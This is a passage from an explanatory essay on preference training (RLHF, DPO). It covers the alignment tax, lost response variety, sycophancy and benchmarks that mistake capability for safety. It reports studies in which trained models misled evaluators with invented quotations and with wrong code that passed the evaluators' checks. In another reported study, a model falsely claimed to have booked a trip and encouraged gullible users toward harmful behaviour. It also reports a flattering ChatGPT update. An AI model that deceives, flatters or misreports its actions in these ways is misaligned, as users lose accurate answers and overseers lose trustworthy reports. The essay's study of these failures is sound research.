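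To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had the summarisers write 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF model's summaries of the same input were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, though they contradicted one another about as often. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model alone can't have caused it. Early tests on instruction-following found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

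*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains the loss of variety by working out what ideal training under a KL penalty would produce. When a prompt has two possible answers, this training multiplies each answer's starting probability by the share of people who prefer it raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one answer, 40% prefer the other, and the starting model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the trained model gives the more popular answer 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives that answer 98% of the time. The paper links this exaggeration of majority preferences to the tendency of RLHF and DPO models to be highly confident whether or not they are right.

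This explanation implies that a stronger KL penalty should preserve more variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both the quality and the variety of the summaries fell, so the ideal formula does not fully describe how reinforcement learning behaves in practice.

When preference training makes a model's responses more alike, someone who wants one good summary loses nothing. Variety matters more for writing fiction, or for sampling many solutions to a hard problem and keeping the one that works. It also helps people judge how certain a model is, because they can ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) treats this loss of variety, or "response homogenization", as an alignment tax in its own right.

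### Recent measurements

Preference training can still be costly for current open models. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. These are the results for the helpfulness comparisons:

| Training data | Alignment score | General score |
|---|---|---|
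| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 76.9 |
| All 43,835 pairs | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 64.8 | 74.8 |
| Selected 5% of pairs | 66.3 | 76.0 |

The team held back some pairs of answers from training. The alignment score is the percentage of these pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to the answer people chose than to the one they rejected.

 The general score is the average of five tests covering knowledge, science questions, programming, mathematics and following precise instructions.

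Kim and colleagues selected pairs of answers that had about equal per-token probability under the starting model, were similar in length, and differed in wording from the general tests. If the model already strongly favours one answer, training either reinforces or has to reverse that preference, and both can disturb its other skills. A large difference in length makes the update bigger without adding information about quality.

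Most of the recovery in general performance came from training on less data. Compared with training on every pair, the random 5% recovered 3.3 points and the selected 5% recovered 4.5. Careful selection did more for the alignment score, which ended slightly higher than with the full data. The team tuned its method on held-back questions from the same five tests, so the benefit might be smaller on other tests. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 2.3 points when trained on all the pairs.

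It isn't clear that the full data made Llama better aligned in any broader sense. The alignment score isn't based on anything the model writes, and the model had already learned to follow instructions before this training. Its score fell most on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, from 80.6 to 70.7. Kim and colleagues count IFEval as a test of general capability, but by Christiano's definition, a model that writes five paragraphs when the user asks for two is less aligned if it could have written two. Part of this alignment tax may therefore be a loss of alignment rather than capability.

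The effect on other tasks also depends on the training algorithm. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods on a Llama 3 model, keeping everything else the same. The standard method limits each update with a cut-off, beyond which it neither pushes the model further nor pulls it back. The new method replaces the cut-off with a penalty that grows as the model moves. The standard method lowered the average score on six general tests from 60.3 to 53.1 (a 12% loss), while the new one lowered it to 57.7 (a 4% loss). Yet the two methods brought similar gains on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judges the answers. The model's score rose from 6.5 to 21.8 with the standard method and to 20.1 with the new one.

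The standard method's effects were also uneven across tests. The model's score on school maths problems rose from 76 to 81 and its MMLU score hardly changed, but its score on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, fell from 72 to 54, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The model may have lost less common sense than this drop suggests. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF narrows the range of what a model is likely to write, so a rigidly formatted test may offer only answers worded in ways the model would never use.

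Other recent work reports smaller or more selective losses. *Dual Optimal* (2026), which trained models to adopt a particular persona, found that most alignment methods preserved general reasoning, while one form of supervised fine-tuning damaged it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes the loss under a variant of DPO as "task-selective". For comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to align models by changing the pretraining data instead, and this lowered performance by 2 to 4 points on average.

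DPO also produced large gains for Olmo 3, whose developers had built their preference data to improve its abilities. But when Llama was trained with DPO on Anthropic's conversations, its score on school maths problems fell by nearly 9 points. The models differ too, but the contrast suggests that whether preference training raises or lowers performance on other tasks depends heavily on what the comparisons reward.

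### Is a negative tax good for safety?

Ouyang and colleagues argue that a high alignment tax encourages people to use unaligned models, because those would be more capable. Developers might then never adopt the alignment technique. If alignment training instead improves performance (a negative tax), companies would align their models even under strong competition and without any law or agreement requiring it. Bai and colleagues conclude that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

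This argument works best for the parts of alignment that customers want. Helpfulness is one of them, but avoiding harm can conflict with it. In Bai and colleagues' study, reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people judged less harmful, and the reverse was also true. One early policy became very hard to provoke into harmful answers but wasn't very helpful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when they could lead to harm. A company may need a reason other than customer demand, such as regulation or its reputation, to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

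That loss may shrink as models grow. When Bai and colleagues trained their reward models with ten times as much weight on harmlessness, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

The main reply to the adoption argument is that a negative alignment tax also makes AI more valuable, which attracts investment that may partly fund more dangerous models. Critics say this happened after ChatGPT was released.

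The strength of this reply depends partly on whether preference training replaces larger models or makes them more worthwhile. In the InstructGPT study, labellers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a far larger one trained without it, which is some evidence for replacement. But in Bai and colleagues' study, only the larger models gained from RLHF, which gives a company more reason to build large models. InstructGPT's training also used so little computation compared with pretraining that a company could easily pay for both.

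## Does higher human approval mean the model does what people want?

Higher approval shows that a model does more of what people want only if the people judging it can tell whether it does. If they can't, training on their judgements can make a model more persuasive or more agreeable without making its answers better. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, though they disagree about how often ordinary RLHF makes models more persuasive in this way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users.

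### Three measures of a good answer

RLHF involves three measures of an answer: whether it is what people want, such as a summary without invented facts; whether a rater who spends a few minutes on it approves of it; and the reward model's score, which predicts the rater's choice. Training directly raises only the score, and developers hope that answers will improve on the other two measures as the score rises.

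When a model is over-optimised, a higher score no longer means higher approval from raters. Developers can detect this by asking people to judge the trained model's outputs. But if raters' approval doesn't match what people want, as in case C of the library example, asking the same raters again won't reveal the mismatch.

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

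approval rate = c·a + (1 − c)·f

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 72.5% even though the model is right no more often than before. The approval rate would also rise to about 72.5% if raters judged as before but the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 81%. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these changes occurred.

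### An experiment in which approval rose and correctness didn't

To separate approval from correctness, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

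The team first trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for each task, to imitate good examples, and then applied reinforcement learning with PPO. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a trial had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results correlated with people's judgements almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

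People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

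| Setting | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed doesn't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

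The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, depending on the setting.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to find out what had changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from one option to the other partway through.

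The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed the three to five tests evaluators tried. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, even though it passed 58% of the official tests.

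Approval can also fail to rise much when a model improves. When the team trained the models on correctness itself, correctness did rise, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the earlier training. The question-answering model had learned to pick better answers but wasn't rewarded for explaining them well, so evaluators often said they weren't sure.

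Taken at face value, the main result is that the models became more persuasive, but neither better at the tasks nor better aligned. They solved hardly any more problems, and someone relying on them would have accepted more mistakes.

### The reward model had never received the story

The question-answering result has a serious weakness, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the experiment's code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two problems with the information the models received.

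First, the reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the story, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real or an answer correct. They could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. Second, the policy received just the opening of each story, because the code cut the input to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in about 87% of cases it judged that they didn't contain enough information to settle the questions. So the policy usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't penalise wrong guesses.

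They fixed both problems for the general reward model. This required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

To find out which change mattered, the team kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the stories. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but now it didn't, even without the stories. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented this, but the team didn't test them separately.

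The re-examination covers only one of the three settings, and no people judged the repaired model's answers. The repaired model still gets 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those answers could be more convincing than before. The most striking part of the original result, people's approval of wrong answers, therefore remains untested in the repaired set-up.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment either. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read. But the programming reward did come from running each program, so it measured something real, though incompletely. In the LessWrong version of the critique (2025), the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the programming result.

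In that version, the original team replies that they deliberately gave the reward model limited information, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This is a fair description of their evaluators, who had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes around fifteen minutes to read. The team adds that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the models to deceive people. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't explain why it was left out.

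The critics answer that human judges in the earlier research that inspired this design also couldn't read the full story, but they had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real. The critics don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

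The two sets of results are compatible. Training can produce falsehoods that also persuade people when the reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones, but the same kind of training can mostly reward correct answers when the reward model can check them against a source. The original study's figures therefore aren't estimates for RLHF in general, and are more relevant to tasks where raters can't check the answer themselves. For example, a rater can read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary of it, but may have to take much of a long technical report on trust.

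### Why training can increase agreement

To persuade someone of a wrong answer, a model has to build a good case for it. Sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong, is much easier because the user has already supplied the answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes sycophancy more common.

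Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does. The model can agree or correct this mistake. Ideal training under a KL penalty weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing answers get higher rewards than correcting ones.

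Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL penalty's strength. With β as the strength of the penalty, as in the formulas above, the share of agreeing answers after training is

p·exp(A/β) / [p·exp(A/β) + (1 − p)·exp(C/β)]

where p is their share before training, A is the reward for agreeing and C is the reward for correcting. Say 30% of the model's answers agree with the user and earn a reward of 1, while the rest correct the user and earn 0.5. With β = 1, the weight of the agreeing answers is 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, and the weight of the others is 0.7 × 1.65, or 1.15. Agreeing answers therefore make up 0.82/1.97 of the total, or 41%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, they make up 98%. If correcting answers earned 1 and agreeing answers 0.5, the same training at β = 1 would reduce agreement from 30% to 21%.

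Shapira and colleagues point out that training hardly increases sycophancy if the model is already confident enough in the truth that it almost never agrees. At β = 1, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends at 1.6%. But with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the same model ends at 60%.

Real answers of each kind vary in reward, so the kind with the higher average doesn't always become more common. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten correcting answers get 0 and one in ten is so well explained that it gets 3, for an average of 0.3. If 30% of answers agree before training, light training (β = 2) raises that share to 34%, because most corrections score badly. Stronger training (β = 0.5) lowers it to 7%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few excellent corrections. Likewise, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make strong training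 increase sycophancy even when corrections have a higher average reward.

### How raters' preferences become a reward for agreement

In this theory, optimisation amplifies a reward bias that comes from how people compare agreeing answers with correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. If the reward model fits people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers therefore get a higher average reward than correcting ones when these log odds, averaged over all such pairs, favour agreement.

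Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If nine in ten agreeing answers sound reasonable and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time, agreement wins about 54% of comparisons. But the log odds of winning are 0.41 for the reasonable answers and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so the average across all agreeing answers is slightly below zero. The reward model would therefore score corrections slightly higher on average, even though people usually chose agreement.

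Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may think it is kinder to support the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same misconception as the user, and so mark a correction down as a mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, or by following a correct answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for reward models from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

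These reward models scored the true answer higher on most prompts, but it is still worrying that they scored the wrong answer higher on a third. Part of the difference may come from style, because the team asked for support in one set of answers and accuracy in the other, and didn't control for length or warmth. A reward model that gives encouraging language higher scores would seem to reward agreement.

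They then tested whether these scores predicted a model's behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, and used best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. In a separate comparison, a Llama 3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, but this is weaker evidence about RLHF in general because it involves only one pair of models.

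Sycophancy of this kind counts as misalignment under the Codex test. Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes even without a hint from the user, which they treat as failures of competence. A model that answers the neutral question correctly but then changes its answer to agree with the user could have done better. If preference training makes this more common, approval can rise while alignment falls, with no change in the model's knowledge.

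### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the λ that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. In the muscle example, λ is 0.5, which equals the extra reward that agreeing answers had received. Both kinds of answer then get the same reward, and agreement stays at 30%.

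This correction only stops training from making sycophancy worse, so a model that agrees with 30% of false beliefs before training will still agree with 30% afterwards. The penalty also requires recognising agreement, which can be implicit, and knowing which beliefs are false. Penalising agreement with every user would teach the model to contradict people who are right. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit those too.

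Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is optimal under ideal conditions, but they haven't trained a model with it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N selection. It is unclear how much of the usefulness gained from preference training a developer could keep while correcting the reward this way.

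### Feedback from users and from paid raters

If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the rater is the user. Shapira and colleagues make this conjecture but don't test it. Users are the raters when companies collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot.

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations. The developer can train them, give them written standards and ask them to check facts, as OpenAI did for its 2020 summarisation study. Users judge answers to their own questions, often immediately and without checking. They know better than any rater what they wanted, and their feedback costs the developer nothing. But they have a stake in being told they are right, and they may rate advice before they find out whether it was good.

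OpenAI added user feedback of this kind when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

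The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". For example, suppose the main reward favours a correction by 0.3 points and user feedback favours agreement by 0.5. If the developer adds the two with equal weight, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.2, so training increases sycophancy instead of reducing it as before.

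Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from OpenAI, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

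This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include experiments that separate the effect of user feedback from the other changes. But the release is a clear case of users approving of behavior the developer didn't intend. The account also suggests that preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy, since OpenAI believed its earlier mix of rewards had limited it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the same incentive in a more controlled, though more artificial, setting. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from users simulated by other language models, using an algorithm that learns from individual ratings instead of comparisons. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test situations, but harmful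 behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

In one situation, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. In another situation, users described a temptation such as drug use and rated the model highly if it encouraged them to give in, so the model learned to encourage them.

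Most people wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the second experiment with a mix of users, only a few of whom were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average approval rate, or a spot check of ordinary conversations, would probably have missed the problem.

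The standard remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though in some cases the trained model manipulated users in subtler ways. Manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

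The results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four situations was unrealistic. The study doesn't measure how many real users would reward such answers, but it shows that a small minority can be enough if the model can tell who they are.

Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The critics accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. They question only whether training on paid raters' judgements does so to the extent the experiment suggested. So far, the evidence against training on user feedback is stronger than the evidence against training on paid raters' judgements.

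### Good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agents

A model can also be badly trained for situations that raters never judge, even if they approve everything they see. This matters when a model trained on conversations starts working as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Anthropic described such a gap in May 2026, when it explained why its Claude models had misbehaved in tests of "agentic misalignment". These tests simulate tasks in which a model working as an agent can act against the people it works for. The company considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded the misconduct, whether the misconduct had spread from other parts of training, or whether the safety training had not covered situations like these.

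Anthropic concluded that the third was largely responsible. Most of the data used to train the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat-based RLHF, and none of that chat data involved an agent using tools. Such data had been enough for earlier models, but in the agent tests Claude seems to have fallen back on patterns from pretraining.

Preference training rewards good behaviour only on the prompts it uses. That behaviour often carries over to other prompts, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will carry over from answering a question to operating a company's email.

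Better raters wouldn't solve this problem if they still saw only conversations. Developers would also have to collect judgements of agents carrying out tasks, and show raters what the agent did as well as what it reported. A rater who read only the booking assistant's final message would approve it even though the assistant never booked the trip.

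## Can evaluations tell alignment progress from capability progress?

Evaluations can partly separate alignment progress from capability progress if they test the same model before and after preference training. Most published comparisons instead test different models, and the more capable ones tend to do better on many of the tests labeled "safety" or "alignment", whatever effect their fine-tuning had.

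### Do safety scores follow general ability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked which safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. Co-author Dan Hendrycks had also co-written the earlier advice to measure every safety method's side effects on general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models, so that tests with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

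Next, they reduced the 12 scores to one with principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with one axis per test. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, and a model's position along it is its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is the weight the component gives that test. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so this single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

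Finally, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer. This correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Take five invented models, with rank 1 the lowest:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
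|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 50 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 60 | 5 |

Only C and D differ between the two orders, each by one rank. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Ren and colleagues would write this as 90%. These are some of their results for real chat models:

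| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language-model judge rates higher | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | More votes from visitors | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence closer to accuracy | 20.1% |
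| MACHIAVELLI | More ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as their "alignment" benchmarks. The two correlated with capability about as closely as the capability tests correlated with one another (67.5% on average), so by this measure they look like capability tests themselves. They correlated almost as closely with the amount of computation used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability.

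More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of how a model tends to behave may not. This distinction resembles the one between what a model can do and what it tries to do. They warn against relying on it without measuring whether it holds.

### Should researchers align models with preferences at all?

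Ren and colleagues also list common arguments for and against alignment research and call them all "dubious". They want to show that such arguments are poor predictors of the measurements.

One argument for separating the two is that a powerful system might do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. If the system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme. Another argument is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goals don't, so good alignment scores in familiar situations wouldn't guarantee alignment in new ones. Supporters also distinguish how much an AI can do from how easily people can direct it.

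On the other hand, people prefer smarter models. If labellers choose between answers that differ in competence, training on their choices rewards competence, and an AI that satisfied every preference would have to be extremely capable. Critics also complain that researchers narrow alignment in practice, first from human values to preferences, then to preferences about business tasks such as summarising, completing code and editing copy, which leaves only "business alignment". Some preferences also aren't worth satisfying, because people want things they will regret or that harm others.

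The complaint about business tasks fits InstructGPT well, since most of its training prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The point about smarter models correctly describes what the training rewards, but a model may be learning only to use competence it already had.

### What later studies found

Later studies support the warning about safety benchmarks, but they also show how much such correlations depend on the tests, scores and models chosen.

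Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as closely as two tests of the same capability did, which fits Ren and colleagues' use of a single capability score. But safety benchmarks often ranked the models differently even when they shared a label, so a good result on one test of a safety property may be weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

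The team also found that BBQ, a popular bias test, seems to measure something other than bias. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, and developers report its accuracy score as a measure of bias. Models' ranks on BBQ matched their ranks on reasoning tests more closely than they matched their ranks on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 76.8% between models' capability and their scores on the BBQ questions that give enough context to answer.

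*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' scores on F1, the benchmark's standard metric, had a correlation of 0.76 with their MMLU scores. The share of safe records that a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. So whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on how the same answers are scored. F1 is also flawed here, because a program that labeled every record unsafe would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

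Small samples misled Wang and colleagues at first. The 0.16 came from 20 models, but the first nine had given 0.85. With seven models, R-Judge and a test of harmful compliance seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a firmer basis for conclusions, though several belong to the same families and so aren't independent.

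Other reviews support the same conclusion. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a study by Gringras that found almost no carry-over from one safety benchmark to another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed use only isolated, single-turn exchanges, which omit the long tasks that agents now perform.

### What a correlation across models leaves out

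Desai, Wang and their colleagues compared different models, as Ren's team did. Such comparisons can show that a benchmark rewards ability, but not what preference training did to any particular model.

If the five invented models' safety scores were measured before preference training, and the training then added 30 points to each score without changing any model's ability, the scores would become 50, 60, 80, 70 and 90. Their order would be the same, so their correlation with capability would still be 0.9. The correlation therefore can't show that the whole improvement came from training that added no ability.

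Ren and colleagues' own data show something similar. Chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an average calibration error 11.5% higher, but the correlation between calibration and accuracy barely changed. On TruthfulQA, capability predicted the score well for both base and chat models, but the score rose more steeply with capability among the chat models. This suggests that fine-tuning affected how truthful a model of a given capability was. Ren and colleagues' main analysis couldn't isolate this effect because every model in it had already been fine-tuned for chat, while the models' capabilities varied widely.

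Their warning still applies when a company compares this year's model with last year's. If the new model is larger and gets more votes on Chatbot Arena, its size could explain the entire gain. Calling that gain alignment progress would be safetywashing unless the company also showed what its alignment training contributed.

### Comparing a model with itself

A better test would use copies of the same base model. Researchers would give one copy preference training and leave another unchanged. They could give a third copy supervised fine-tuning at the same cost, to show whether preference comparisons add anything that good examples don't. They would then test every copy for both ability and intent-following.

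To measure ability, evaluators would try to get the best performance out of each copy, using worked examples in the prompt, repeated attempts or brief fine-tuning. Otherwise the base model would score lower for rambling or using the wrong format, and preference training would seem to add an ability the base model already had. To measure intent-following, they would ask clearly for things the copy can do and record how often it does them. To test for sycophancy, for example, they could pick questions the copy answers correctly, then ask them again with a mistaken opinion from the user.

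Suppose these are the shares of faithful summaries, with invented figures:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance anyone could get | 70% | 78% |
| Performance when asked plainly | 30% | 75% |
| Gap | 40 points | 3 points |

A user who asks plainly sees a rise of 45 points. Of these, 8 come from a higher ceiling, which looks like new ability, and 37 come from a smaller gap between what the model can do and what it does. The split is only an estimate, because a better prompt might have got more than 70% out of the original model, in which case less of the improvement was new ability.

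Published experiments have used parts of this design. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same exams before and after RLHF, which tests ability but not how well the model follows intent. Labellers compared InstructGPT's answers with those of a well-prompted GPT-3 of the same size, which tests whether people like the answers but not whether either model could have done better. A full version would combine both kinds of measurement and use judges who hadn't supplied the training data.

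Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule of holding the model constant would last. Early research on recognizing corrupted images, for example, used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work went back to measures that didn't. If a score is popular and a bigger model improves it, developers will be tempted to use a bigger model. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control for general ability into the benchmark.

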